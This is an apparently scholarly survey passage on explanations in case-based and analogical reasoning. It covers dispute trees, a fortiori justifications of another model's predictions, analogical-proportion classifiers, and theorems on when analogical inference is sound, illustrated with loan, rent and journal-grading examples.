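The explanation is a *dispute tree*, which presents the result as a debate between two imaginary players. The proponent puts forward the default. The opponent objects that a small room rented for less, and the proponent replies that a small en-suite room rented for the full amount. The tree must contain every objection to what the proponent has put forward, but only one reply to each, so a second tree with the room in the open-plan flat as the reply is equally valid.

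A tree can also show a user what to change. In another of the paper's examples, Alice wants more than £900 for a small en-suite room. One past en-suite room did not get that much, but a small one with fast internet did. The program rejects Alice's price, and the tree includes the room with fast internet as a reply that failed only because her room lacks it.

### What a dispute tree proves

Čyras and colleagues prove that the program accepts the default exactly when some dispute tree answers every objection. When the outcome is the default, the tree is therefore a proof of it, built from the same attacks that decided the outcome. The reader must still trust that the case base contains no further objection, just as the bank's applicant had to trust that no closer firm existed.

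Trees for the opposite outcome are weaker evidence. Suppose the case base also holds a small en-suite room in an open-plan flat that fell outside the range. This case attacks both of the proponent's replies, so the small room is accepted again, the default is rejected, and the program's answer to Bob is that his rent is unreasonable. *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) gives a legal example in which one added precedent also reverses the prediction by limiting an older one.

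The explanation for Bob is now a tree in which this new objection defeats the en-suite reply. The tree doesn't show that the open-plan reply fails too. If the added lodging had been a small en-suite room with a gym, there would still be a tree of the same form, but the open-plan reply would have survived and the rent would have counted as reasonable. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) instead explains predictions with arbitrated dispute trees. For an outcome against the default, the winner must present a successful attack on the default argument, which Bob's tree leaves unproven.

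A tree may also omit a case that decides the outcome. Čyras and colleagues call a past case *nearest* if all its factors occur in the new problem and no other such case has all those factors plus others. They prove that when there is only one nearest case, it determines the outcome, whatever the default. Suppose the added small, en-suite, open-plan lodging was within Bob's range after all. It is then the only nearest case, but neither tree includes it, because it has the same outcome as the replies and past cases attack only cases with a different outcome.

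If the clerk changes only the stored answer for the omitted lodging, the outcome flips, but changing only the answer for the en-suite room, which the tree cites, leaves the outcome the same. Every step in the tree is correct, but a landlord who wanted to contest the record that mattered most would not find it there. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) adds a support relation between cases with the same answer, so the debate can also include cases that agree with one another.

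The explanation must also show the default outcome. Suppose a new problem has factors A, B and C, and there are two past cases, one with only A and the answer "yes", the other with only B and the answer "no". If the default is "no", the first case attacks it and nothing attacks that case, so the outcome is "yes". If the default is "yes", the second case attacks it in the same way, so the outcome is "no". The two precedents are equally near and disagree, so the designer's choice of default determines the outcome. Unexpectedly, the outcome is the opposite of the default, because in this method a single unanswered objection defeats the default.

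A complete explanation must also cover how the input got its factors before the debate began. In Bob's example, a person wrote the factors down. In the 2023 report on case relevance, they came from the splits of a decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a series of learned questions about attributes such as age and capital. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) builds AA-CBR on top of a neural network. A dispute tree can show exactly how factors led to an outcome without explaining why the program attributed those factors to this input.

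### Arguing for another model's answer

Argumentation over cases can be used to make predictions or to explain the output of a separate machine-learning model. Gould and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two uses in *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning*. Prakken and Ratsma designed their method for the second. It has access to the training data, a list of which outcome each attribute supports, and the model's answer, but not to the model's workings.

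Suppose a model predicts that the plaintiff will win the new trade-secrets dispute. The method again stages a debate, but the prediction fixes the winner in advance. The proponent cites Case 1, one of the most similar past cases with the predicted outcome. The opponent points out that Case 1 involved deception, which is missing here, and that this product can be reverse-engineered. The opponent can also cite Case 2, which the defendant won.

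The proponent then plays down the differences by arguing that bribery is as dishonest a way of getting a secret as deception, and that reverse engineering is just another way in which the information was available. With these substitutions, Case 1 has the same factors as the new dispute and forces a win for the plaintiff, which also rebuts the argument from Case 2. The debate shows that precedent supports the prediction under these two assumptions, which a lawyer can accept or reject.

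AA-CBR, by contrast, would return the default outcome for the same dispute, whichever outcome that is, because each of the two past cases has a factor that the new dispute lacks, so the new dispute attacks both. Its explanation would cite only the past case that went against the default, as an objection that fails because the new dispute does not share all of that case's factors. Prakken and Ratsma consider this a weakness because the reader learns less about the arguments on each side, but it is a strength for faithfulness, since no past case determined AA-CBR's answer. Their own debate is much more informative about the law, but it does not show that the predicting model ever compared deception with bribery.

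Prakken and Ratsma's method shows how a second, more interpretable model could justify the prediction, and they write that the explanation "can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". They also prove that the proponent can always win if the case base holds a past case with the predicted outcome that the proponent can cite. The proof relies on letting the proponent dismiss a difference between the cases without citing anything to offset it. If the model had predicted a win for the defendant, the method would have produced a winning argument for that outcome. The existence of a justification is therefore no evidence about the model, and the user has to look at how many questionable assumptions the justification needs.

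Prakken and Ratsma did measure how often a prediction needed none. They used records of telephone customers who stayed or left ("churned") and of applicants to a master's programme, with a different classifier making the predictions for each. The table gives the share of predictions for which some past case with the predicted outcome had no relevant difference from the new one:

| | Churn, sample of 500 | Churn, all 7,032 | Admissions, 500 |
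|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 75.6% | 96.9% | 95.1% |
| Incorrect predictions | 59.3% | 93.5% | 68.8% |

Needing no assumptions is a useful sign that a prediction is right on the admissions data, but it means little on the full churn data, where a precedent also forced 93.5% of the wrong predictions. The churn case base is large and very inconsistent. For more than half of its customers, another customer with an equally strong or stronger profile for the same outcome had the opposite outcome, so precedents are often available for both sides. Each customer also had an average of about 77 equally good precedents, so the choice of which one to cite is rather arbitrary.

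These percentages measure agreement between a model's outputs and the records it learned from. They don't measure whether the explanation matches the model's reasoning, and Prakken and Ratsma do not present them that way. *A Fortiori Case Based Reasoning From Theory to Data* (Van Woerkom et al., 2024) reports a defence of citing training examples: they are real evidence because they serve as the standard the model adheres to. This supports using them to justify a prediction, but a model can fit its training labels closely without comparing a new input with any training example.

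Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, use "justification" only for explanations made without access to the model, and say that these do not explain its actual behaviour. To deal with inconsistent records, they changed the method so that the proponent prefers precedents that the rest of the case base supports. They also made it possible to run the method without the training data, using the model's own earlier predictions as precedents. This second change brings the justification somewhat closer to the model, since a bank could then show an applicant that the model had previously refused a stronger firm. That would be true evidence of how the model behaves, but it would not explain why the model behaves that way.

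Later work by the same group ties the assumptions to the model too. The proponent may say that good values on some attributes make up for bad values on others only if, by SHAP estimates, the model gives more weight to the good ones. One version requires the combined importance of the good ones to be more than three times that of the bad ones. Any errors in the estimates then carry over into the justification.

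### From justification to prediction

*An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2026) goes further by using the debate to make the prediction. With no prediction to defend, the program plays the game for both outcomes, and the proponent may no longer dismiss a difference without offering anything in return. If the proponent can win for only one outcome, the program predicts it, and the winning argument is then the actual basis of the prediction. If the proponent can win for both or neither, the program predicts a default outcome, which in these experiments was the more common one.

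Peters and colleagues conclude that the method performs comparably to decision trees on some tasks, though it may rely on its default, which is to give the more common answer when precedent does not settle the question. How often it does so affects both its accuracy and its explanations. In their data on terrorist incidents, where the method had to identify suicide attacks, always giving the more common answer would have been right 94.8% of the time. For any incident decided by default, the accurate explanation is that precedent did not settle the question and the method gave the more common answer. Peters and colleagues see some value in that explanation, because an official can learn from it that past cases do not clearly support either decision.

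Even when the debate decides the outcome, the trace is incomplete unless it shows where the trade-offs came from. In these experiments, the program learned which attributes outweigh others from SHAP scores for a separate, opaque classifier trained on the same data. An official could follow every step of the argument but would still have to trust that classifier on whether one attribute makes up for another.

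## How does an analogical proportion produce a prediction, and what explains it?

Nearest-neighbour methods compare a new problem with past cases one at a time, whereas an analogical proportion compares two pairs of items. "The calf is to the cow as the foal is to the mare" means that the calf differs from the cow in the same way as the foal differs from the mare, even if the calf doesn't resemble the mare. A program can use such matching differences to infer an unknown answer. It can then show three past cases as evidence, though some of them may look quite unlike the new one.

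### Six valid patterns

Take a single yes/no attribute, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Bounhas, Prade and Richard (2022), in *Some Recent Advances in Reasoning Based on Analogical Proportions*, give this definition:

a:b::c:d = ((a ∧ ¬b) ≡ (c ∧ ¬d)) ∧ ((¬a ∧ b) ≡ (¬c ∧ d)).

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ≡ means "has the same truth value as". The first half requires the attribute to go from yes to no between a and b exactly when it does so between c and d. The second half requires the same of a change from no to yes. Of the 16 ways to combine four yes/no values, six satisfy the formula:

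| a, b, c, d | What the pattern means |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 | all four items agree |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 0 | the same change occurs within both pairs |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 0 | nothing changes within either pair, but the pairs differ |

The pattern 0, 1, 1, 0 is invalid because the first pair changes from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0. Swapping b and c keeps a valid pattern valid, so a:c::b:d holds whenever a:b::c:d does. When items have several attributes, the proportion must hold for each attribute separately.

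A nominal attribute, such as a firm's trade, can take more than two values. For any two different values g and h, the valid patterns are gggg, ghgh and gghh. "Baker, builder, baker, builder" is therefore valid, but no fourth value completes "baker, builder, builder".

With numbers, a proportion can hold to a degree. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, puts every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 and scores it as

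v(a,b,c,d) = 1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)| if a − b and c − d have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

If two firms have debts of 0.8 and 0.5 on this scale and two others have 0.7 and 0.3, the differences are 0.3 and 0.4 and the score is 0.9. The sign condition can make the score change abruptly. If the first two firms had the same debt and the other two differed by 0.01, the score would be 0, because zero and a positive number have different signs.

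A program can also compare ratios instead of differences. *Learning to Rank based on Analogical Reasoning* (2017) calls proportions based on ratios geometric and those based on differences arithmetic. The choice affects the answer to "10 is to 20 as 50 is to what?", which is 60 by differences and 100 by ratios.

The program must then combine the attribute scores. Hüllermeier suggests averaging them, among other options. With five attributes, four perfect scores and one score of 0 average 0.8, so a seemingly strong analogy can include an attribute on which the two pairs differ in opposite directions. The strict definition amounts to taking the lowest score, which here is 0. A reader who sees only "0.8" needs to know how the program combined the scores.

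### A prediction from three firms

Suppose the bank records three yes/no attributes and has a new applicant, d:

| Firm | In construction | Has a guarantor | Over five years old | Loan approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? |

The attribute columns, read downwards, are 0, 0, 1, 1; 0, 1, 0, 1; and 1, 1, 1, 1. All three patterns are valid, so a:b::c:d holds on the attributes. Analogical inference assumes that the proportion also holds on the answers, so the program solves 0:1::0:x. The only valid pattern that begins with 0, 1, 0 ends in 1, so the program approves the loan.

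A nearest-neighbour program with k = 3 and an equal vote would have refused the application, because two of the same three firms were refused. The records alone therefore cannot explain the decision. The applicant also has to know that the program paired a with b and c with the applicant, and that it checked what a guarantor had changed.

Some label equations have no solution. If the bank had approved firm c, the program would have to solve 0:1::1:x, and no valid pattern begins with 0, 1, 1. In general, x equals c's label if a and b have the same label, and b's label if a and c have the same label. If neither condition holds, the program can't make a prediction from the three firms.

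### The full classifier

A real case base usually contains many triples that form a proportion with the new item. The basic classifier works like this:

1. It goes through every triple (a, b, c) of stored cases and keeps those for which a:b::c:d holds on all attributes.
2. For each one, it solves the equation on the labels and drops the triple if there is no solution.
3. It counts each solution as a vote and predicts the label with the most votes.

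The vote is necessary because triples can predict different labels. Their predictions are guaranteed to be correct only when the labels follow an affine function, a restricted kind of rule, but Bounhas and colleagues point out that only a majority of the votes must be correct.

With n stored cases, there are n choices for each of a, b and c, so there are n³ triples. A bank with 1,000 records would have to check a billion triples for each applicant. Swapping b and c gives the same vote, which saves about half the work but doesn't change the cubic growth.

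When items have many attributes, there may be no triple that forms an exact proportion with the new item. The classifier in *Analogical Dissimilarity* (2014) therefore measures how far each triple is from forming one and predicts by a vote among the closest triples. It leaves out triples whose label equation has no solution.

Bounhas and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the search. The first is to consider only those c that are near neighbours of d, which did no harm in earlier experiments. The second is to select *competent pairs* during training. A pair (a, b) shows a change in some attributes and what happened to the label. The program checks how often other stored pairs with the same change support the same inference, and keeps the pairs that predict well. With both restrictions, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of cases, and many fewer triples vote.

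On six small collections of 432 to 743 examples, selecting triples in this way raised accuracy on five and kept it at 100% on the sixth. The largest gain was on the Monk2 benchmark, from 70.7% to 100%. But selection also changes what an explanation has to include. If the bank's program has discarded every pair of firms for which a guarantor made no difference, the remaining votes may be unanimous, and an applicant who sees only those votes will not learn that the records contained counterexamples.

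A second classifier from the same paper handles counterexamples explicitly. It takes a near neighbour c of the new item d and finds all stored pairs that differ in the same way as c and d. If the label never changes within these pairs, the program gives d the label of c. If it always changes, the program predicts the same change for d. If it changes in only some pairs, the program looks for a property that separates those pairs from the rest. For example, if adding a guarantor turned refusals into approvals for profitable firms but not for firms making a loss, the program would check whether the applicant makes a profit. If it finds no such property, it moves on to another neighbour. The program then takes a vote among the neighbours that yield an answer.

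This classifier reached 100% on Monk2, against 64.4% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and did at least as well as the latter on the other five datasets. Its trace also shows under what conditions the change mattered. Bounhas and colleagues note that the results need confirming with more extensive experiments. A property found in a handful of pairs may separate them by chance, and the trace would present it in the same way as a reliable one.

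### Explaining a journal's grade

Hüllermeier proposed using analogies as explanations, whether or not the classifier works by analogy. He illustrated the idea with 172 pure mathematics journals, graded A*, A, B or C. The data describe each journal by its citations per year, its impact factor (the average number of citations per recent article), how quickly others cite its articles, how many articles it publishes, and the median age of its cited articles.

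With an explanation by similarity, the manager of a B journal learns that a similar journal also has a B. The manager may wonder how similar the two journals need to be, and whether the remaining difference would justify an A. An explanation by analogy uses that difference. It takes two A journals, a and c, and one B journal, b, such that a is to b as c is to the manager's journal. If a and b differ only in that a publishes 100 more articles a year, the manager learns that such a gap can separate an A from a B.

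An analogy can also show that a difference is too small to matter. If the manager thinks her journal is slightly better than c, another B journal, the explanation can cite two more B journals with the same gap between them.

Hüllermeier's example from the actual data is a journal graded C that scores at most 0.08 on the first four criteria and 1 on the last. He finds an A journal and two B journals that form a proportion with it to a degree of about 0.98. For the grades, the analogy is "A is to B as B is to C", which has no solution under the nominal definition, so the classifier of Bounhas and colleagues would have dropped this triple. The analogy works only if the grades are equal steps on a scale. That is a reasonable additional assumption, but the explanation should state it.

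Rankings suit analogies even better. To explain why a program ranks journal c above journal d, one can cite another pair, a and b, whose order is known and whose scores differ by the same amounts. This doesn't require solving an equation on labels, and neither a nor b has to resemble c or d.

Hüllermeier considers the abundance of analogies an advantage. There may be no similar case close to the new one, but the three cases in an analogy can lie anywhere. The 171 other journals form about five million ordered triples. This abundance is also a drawback when explaining a model's decision, because one can often find a good analogy for a wrong grade too. Hüllermeier calls his evidence anecdotal and leaves open which analogy best explains a prediction, how to combine several, and whether experts would find them useful.

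### Two pairs as evidence for a rule

Prade and Richard read a proportion as evidence about which attributes matter. In the bank's example, the label changes from refused to approved between a and b. Prade argues in *Uncertainty and explanations* that such a change "can only be explained, given this table" by the attributes that changed with it. Here, only the guarantor changed. If the program's answer for d is right, the same change occurs between c and d, in a different trade. The two pairs then look like instances of the rule that a guarantor turns a refusal into an approval, whatever the trade.

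The same four firms can also be compared by trade. Swapping b and c pairs a with c, which differ only in trade and were both refused, so trade made no difference for these firms.

Prade and Richard, in *Multiple viewpoint analogical proportions and their weighting*, show that a program can use a fixed template to turn the columns into a sentence. For the bank, the sentence would be: "Among firms over five years old, a and b are non-construction firms without and with a guarantor, while c and d are construction firms without and with one." Each part of the sentence corresponds to one of the valid patterns.

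Lim, Prade and Richard (2022), in *Using Analogical Proportions for Explanations*, compare this reading with the counterfactual explanations and sufficient reasons discussed for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Firm c explains why d was not refused, because it is a real refused firm that differs from d only in lacking a guarantor. The pair (a, b) adds a second context in which the same change had the same effect, which a counterfactual doesn't provide. That makes the suggested rule a little like a sufficient reason, though the rule isn't guaranteed to hold.

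The rule can have exceptions. Suppose the case base also holds two young firms outside construction, a′ without a guarantor and b′ with one, and the bank refused both. Then a′:b′::c:d holds on all three attributes, and the label equation is 0:0::0:x, so x = 0 and the prediction is that the loan should be refused. This quadruple is as exact as the first, so with only these five firms on record, the vote would be tied.

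In *Explications analogiques* (2022), Prade and Richard describe such a conflict as a dispute, much like debates over precedent. One person argues that what happened in one situation will happen in another. The opponent objects that the situations differ in an important way. The first person then cites a pair of situations that differ in the same way but had the same outcome, and the opponent can reply with a pair in which that difference changed the outcome. A single quadruple is therefore one move in an argument, and its force depends on how many pairs each side has.

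### Counting the pairs

A method presented in 2024 includes this count in its explanations. It first estimates which attributes are relevant, using an index based on comparisons between pairs of items, of the kind proposed in *Analogical Relevance Index* (Lim, Prade and Richard, 2023). To explain why d received its label, the method finds a nearby item c with a different label and collects the stored pairs (a, b) that differ on the relevant attributes in the same way as c and d. It then reports how many of these pairs also have the same change of label. For example, if 40 pairs of firms differ only in whether they have a guarantor, and the decision changes from refusal to approval in 34 of them, the bank can report 34 out of 40.

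In experiments, the index worked well on artificial data whose labels came from known yes/no formulas, so the experimenters could check which attributes mattered. It also worked on a range of formulas like those that occur in real data. It failed on some artificial datasets, as did the four established measures it was compared with, which included mutual information and Shapley values (the basis of SHAP). Experiments on the explanations, using both artificial and real data, indicated that they were plausible and largely understandable to people.

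The frequency is clearly better than one hand-picked quadruple because it also shows the six opposing pairs. But the method uses analogy as a stand-in for whatever classifier produced the label, so whether the count describes the actual decision depends on that classifier.

### What one quadruple leaves out

If the program itself decided by analogical vote, a complete explanation exists: every triple that voted, its label equation and its solution. This can be a very long list, but it compresses well. All triples with the same c involve the same change from c to d, so the bank can report one line for each c. Suppose the program used two near neighbours, both of them refused:

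| Neighbour c | What the applicant has that c lacks | Votes to approve | Votes to refuse | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a guarantor | 34 | 10 | 3 |
| Second | over five years in business | 18 | 38 | 5 |

The program approves the loan by 52 votes to 48. A letter that shows one quadruple from the first row would be true, since the program did count it, but it would not show how close the vote was. The frequency for the first neighbour, 34 out of 47 pairs, also leaves this out because it covers only the pairs that disagree about guarantors and omits the other neighbour, whose pairs mostly voted to refuse. The bank should add the total vote to either explanation, as it should with a partial list of nearest neighbours.

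Because both neighbours were refused, a pair votes to approve only if its label changed from refused to approved. A pair whose label stayed the same votes to refuse, even if the bank approved both firms. A pair that went from approved to refused is not counted, because the equation 1:0::0:x has no solution, although most people would take such a pair as evidence against the rule. An applicant who knew only that "similar changes were compared" would probably misunderstand how all these pairs are treated.

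A single quadruple may be only weakly connected to the prediction, as changing a stored answer shows. If the bank corrected firm b's record from approved to refused, the equation for the displayed quadruple would become 0:0::0:x and its vote would switch. If b appeared in no other triple, the total would be 51 to 49 and the loan would still be approved. But if b appeared in three triples in all, each voting to approve before the correction, the total would be 49 to 51 and the loan would be refused. The applicant cannot tell from the quadruple which of these is the case.

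The four cases also don't reveal which attributes were chosen for the comparison. In Prade and Richard's example, a chickadee is to an albatross as a mouse is to an elephant, if one considers only size and whether the animal is a bird or a mammal. If one also considers habitat, the fourth animal should be a whale, because the albatross is a marine animal.

They found the same effect in the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress. They solved a proportion for three members using seven of the sixteen recorded votes, then replaced one of the seven and solved it again for the same members. The solutions differed, with 49 members matching the first and 44 matching the second. Adding one attribute to the bank's table could likewise invalidate a quadruple, so that it no longer counts toward the prediction. An explanation should therefore list the attributes on which the proportion had to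 hold, including those that were the same for all four firms.

### When another model made the decision

Bounhas and colleagues describe their explanations as "classifier agnostic", and Lim and colleagues say that the approach no longer needs knowledge of the process that led to the conclusion. This makes the method widely applicable, but it also means that the explanation cannot show which process produced the prediction. Suppose one model approves the applicant because of its guarantor and another approves every firm in the applicant's postcode. If the bank looks for pairs in the same past records, it will find the same quadruple for both models.

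Like Prakken and Ratsma's debates, the explanation can justify the approval without describing the model. It describes a pattern in the bank's past decisions, which may help the bank check whether its records support its policy. But it may be wrong about the cause of those decisions, since Prade's argument holds only "given this table". If every firm with a guarantor also had a well-connected director, and the table had no column for directors, an explanation based on the pairs would attribute the approvals to the guarantor even if the director was the cause.

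As with precedents, the bank can bring the explanation closer to the model by using the model's own outputs instead of the recorded labels. Suppose the model uses only the three attributes in the table, refuses c and approves d. Since these two firms differ only in the guarantor, the guarantor must have made the difference for this applicant, however the model calculates its decision. If the model also refuses a and approves b, the same is true outside construction. These conclusions hold only if the paired firms match on every other input. A method that first discards "irrelevant" attributes may choose a c that differs from d in several of the discarded attributes, and one of those may have changed the model's decision.

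An analogy offered as an explanation can have even less connection to the system's computation. He et al. (2024), in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, studied whether commonsense analogies help lay people who make decisions with an AI system's advice. Such an analogy is a teaching aid, and the system need not have used it to produce the advice.

### Inference from aligned relations

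The proportions above compare values in fixed columns, but in *structure mapping*, a theory of how people reason by analogy, people compare systems of relations. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Seeing the shared relations then prompts people to draw inferences from one set to the other.

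Suppose the bank's case base contains a dairy farm that depended on one supermarket. The supermarket closed, which caused the farm to lose its income, and the loss of income caused it to default on its loan. The new applicant is a theatre that depends on one foundation, and the foundation has just closed. A comparison of attributes such as acreage and number of seats would find almost nothing in common. A structure-mapping program, of which the Structure-Mapping Engine is the best known, works roughly as follows:

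1. It matches relations that occur in both descriptions, here "depends on" and "closed".
2. It works out which elements must correspond. The farm goes with the theatre and the supermarket with the foundation. Each element may have only one counterpart.
3. If several alignments are possible, it prefers one that covers a large, connected system of relations over one that covers scattered matches.
4. It looks for statements about the farm that are connected to the matched relations but missing for the theatre, and carries them over. The theatre will lose its income and default.

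The prediction comes from the alignment, so an explanation that lists the corresponding elements, the matched relations and the statement carried over can be faithful by construction. It is also easy to test. If someone deletes the link between the supermarket's closure and the farm's loss of income, the program should no longer predict that the theatre will lose its income. The name of the old case explains very little, because a theatre manager who receives only the farm's file may not know what the farm and the theatre have in common.

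The explanation depends first on how someone described the two cases. If a clerk wrote that the farm "sells to" the supermarket and that the theatre "receives grants from" the foundation, a program that matches only identical relations would miss the analogy. It could have found the analogy if the clerk had written "depends on" in both files. The prediction can therefore depend on a choice of words made before the program ran, so a complete explanation has to show both descriptions as well as the alignment.

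It also depends on which alignment the program selected. The theatre might align equally well with a museum that lost its only sponsor but survived on ticket sales, and a complete trace would include this rival alignment and its score. The inference that the program transfers from the farm to the theatre is a conjecture. The farm had no other income, but the theatre may have some, and the alignment would not show this unless someone had entered it in the theatre's file.

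## When is a prediction by analogical proportion also correct?

The theatre's default was only a conjecture, as is any label that a program infers from a proportion. Even a faithful list of every triple that voted may explain a wrong answer. An inference is *sound* if it always leads from true records to true labels. Faithfulness is easy to mistake for soundness because an exact proportion between four real firms looks rather like a proof.

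Suppose the bank has a fixed lending policy and followed it in every past decision. A prediction is then correct if it matches the decision the policy requires for the new firm. The policy is a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of attributes, and the program has the value of f only for the stored firms.

### The affine theorem

Couceiro, Hug and colleagues, in *Analogy-preserving Functions* (2017), worked out for which policies analogical inference never makes a mistake when all attributes are yes/no. They call f *analogy-preserving* if, for any four items with a:b::c:d, the solution of the label equation equals f(d) whenever a solution exists. Every prediction is then correct, whatever the case base contains. Their theorem states that the analogy-preserving functions are exactly the *affine* functions, which have the form

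f(x₁, …, xₘ) = α₁x₁ + … + αₘxₘ + α₀.

Each α is 0 or 1, and the addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. An affine policy's decision depends only on whether the firm has an odd or even number of certain attributes. "Approve every firm with a guarantor" is affine. So is "approve if exactly one of two conditions holds", known as exclusive or (XOR). A policy that requires both conditions is not affine.

The bank's four firms from the earlier example show the difference. Their values for "in construction", "has a guarantor" and "over five years old" are (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1).

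| | Policy: guarantor | Policy: construction AND guarantor | Policy: construction XOR guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of a, b, c | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Solution for d | 1 | 0 | none |
| Correct label of d | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the AND policy, the bank refused all three stored firms, so the equation is 0:0::0:x and the program refuses the fourth firm, which the policy would have approved. The prediction is wrong even though the proportion is exact, the records are accurate and the explanation is faithful. Under the XOR policy, the equation 0:1::1:x has no solution, so the program makes no prediction from these firms, which is not an error under the theorem.

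Affine policies are safe because changing an attribute that f picks out always flips the label, while changing any other attribute never does. Two items therefore have the same label exactly when they differ in an even number of the picked-out attributes. If a:b::c:d holds, c and d differ in the same attributes as a and b. So if a and b share a label, c and d do too, and the equation correctly gives d the label of c. The same argument with b and c swapped covers the case where a and c share a label. If a's label differs from those of both b and c, the equation has no solution.

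For the converse, we need an error for every function that isn't affine. There is exactly one way to write a yes/no function as a sum modulo 2 of products of attributes. For example, "x₁ or x₂" is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. A function is affine if none of its products contains more than one attribute. The shortest proof is in Couceiro and Lehtonen (2022), *Galois Theory for Analogical Classifiers*, and it goes as follows:

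1. Take a shortest product with at least two attributes, say x₁x₂x₃.
2. Set x₃ to 1 and every attribute outside the product to 0. This leaves x₁x₂, possibly with x₁, x₂ or 1 added.
3. Whichever of these terms remain, three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ get the same label and the fourth gets the other one.
4. Let d be the odd one out, a the combination that differs from it in both attributes, and b and c the other two. The proportion a:b::c:d holds, and three equal labels predict the same label for d, which is wrong.

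Few policies are affine. With three attributes, 16 of the 256 possible policies are affine, and with eight attributes, only 512 of about 10⁷⁷ are. Couceiro and colleagues acknowledge that purely affine functions are not what one meets in practice. A bank may well require both a guarantor and a profit, but it is unlikely to require exactly one of the two, as an affine policy could.

### Why the vote is often right anyway

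If a policy isn't affine, some case base will produce an error, but the majority vote among the triples can still be right most of the time. Couceiro and colleagues measured this on the three Monk's problems, a set of artificial benchmarks, by storing a random 30% of the possible items and predicting labels for others. They averaged the results over 100 such samples:

| | Votes for the correct label | Final labels that were correct |
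|---|---|---|
| Monk 1 | 73% | 96% |
| Monk 2 | 69% | 96% |
| Monk 3 | 87% | 98% |

On Monk 2, an average of about 31% of the triples that voted on an item gave the wrong label. The 2017 paper offers no theoretical guarantee for the majority vote, so the high accuracy observed on these problems may not carry over to other data.

A second experiment in the paper started from the sum of eight attributes and flipped each label with probability ε. Accuracy fell almost linearly as ε grew, and was no better than chance once ε reached 0.3 to 0.4. The decline was steeper for small case bases, where fewer triples can vote.

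Couceiro, Lehtonen and colleagues (2020), in *When nominal analogical proportions do not fail*, call the conclusions of analogical inference "brittle". They argue that using this kind of inference means enforcing linearity as much as possible, at least locally. The prediction from the bank's quadruple relies on the assumption that a guarantor has the same effect in construction as in other trades. If that is true for these particular firms, the prediction is right, even if the policy as a whole is far from affine.

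### The 4ε bound and its counterexample

One would expect few errors from a policy that is nearly affine. Couceiro, Hug and colleagues tried to prove this in *Behavior of Analogical Inference w.r.t. Boolean Functions* (2018). They call f *ε-close* to affine if some affine function g disagrees with it on at most a share ε of all possible items. Their bound is

P(at least one predicted label is wrong) ≤ 4ε,

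where the probability is taken over all possible case bases.

An error requires four items in proportion whose label equation gives the wrong answer. If f and g agreed on all four, the answer would be right, because g is affine. So at least one of the four must be an exception, an item on which f and g disagree. Each item is an exception with probability at most ε, so the probability that at least one of the four is an exception is at most 4ε. In the paper's more lenient version, the probability that more than a share δ of items get a wrong label is at most 4ε(1 − δ).

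To test the bounds, Couceiro and colleagues started with three affine functions of eight attributes: the first attribute alone, the sum of the first two, and the sum of all eight. They flipped a random share ε of the 256 labels and drew 100 random case bases of 128 items for each resulting function. They reported that the measured probability stayed below the bound for δ = 0, 0.3 and 0.5, and that the bound was tight for 0 and 0.3. By contrast, a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 did better as the function moved away from affine.

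Cunha, Lepage and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Analogical Inference from Boolean to Continuous Domains*, showed that the bound is false. Their counterexample amounts to a policy that approves a firm only if it meets all four conditions. This policy differs from "refuse everyone" on one of the 16 possible combinations, so ε is 1/16 and the bound is 0.25. If the case base contains no firm that meets all four conditions, the bank refused every stored firm, so every triple that forms a proportion with the firm that does meet them wrongly predicts a refusal. Cunha and colleagues checked all 32,768 case bases without that firm by computer. Those containing such a triple make up at least 42% of all possible case bases, so the probability of an error is at least 0.42.

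The mistake in the 2018 argument is adding the four probabilities. Adding them is valid for a single quadruple whose items are each drawn at random, but the bound covers every prediction that a case base can produce, and one exception anywhere is enough for an error.

The 2018 experiment is also hard to reconcile with this. Suppose we flip the label of one of the 256 items. Half the possible case bases lack that item, and in nearly all of these some triple votes on it and gives the wrong label. The probability of at least one error is therefore close to 0.5, but the bound allows only 4/256, or about 0.016. Perhaps the published curves show the average share of wrong labels, which is how Couceiro and Lehtonen later stated the result.

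Cunha and colleagues prove a bound that holds on average, under two conditions. The same number of triples must vote on every possible item, and the stored items in those triples must be no more likely than others to be exceptions. Then the share of votes for approval differs from the correct label, 0 or 1, by at most 4ε on average. A majority can be wrong only where this difference is at least one half, so at most 8ε of all items get a wrong label. The first condition is demanding, though a designer can get around it by using a fixed number of triples for each item. The bound is an average over all possible firms, so it does not guarantee a correct label for any particular applicant, who may be one of the exceptions.

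### Other definitions of analogy

Another definition of analogy might make the inference safe for more policies. Couceiro and Lehtonen examined five definitions for yes/no values. One is the definition with six valid patterns. Another, proposed by the anthropologist Sheldon Klein, also accepts 0:1::1:0 and 1:0::0:1, so every label equation has a solution. A program can use any of the five definitions for the attributes and any of the five for the labels, which gives 25 pairs.

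Their tool is a *Galois connection* between sets of functions and sets of such pairs. It matches each set of pairs with the functions that are error-free under all of them, and each set of functions with the pairs under which they are all error-free. It follows that an error-free policy remains error-free after swapping two attributes, merging them or adding an irrelevant one. With these five definitions, fixing an attribute at a constant value also keeps the policy error-free. A complicated policy therefore fails if fixing some of its attributes turns it into a simple policy that fails, as in the proof above.

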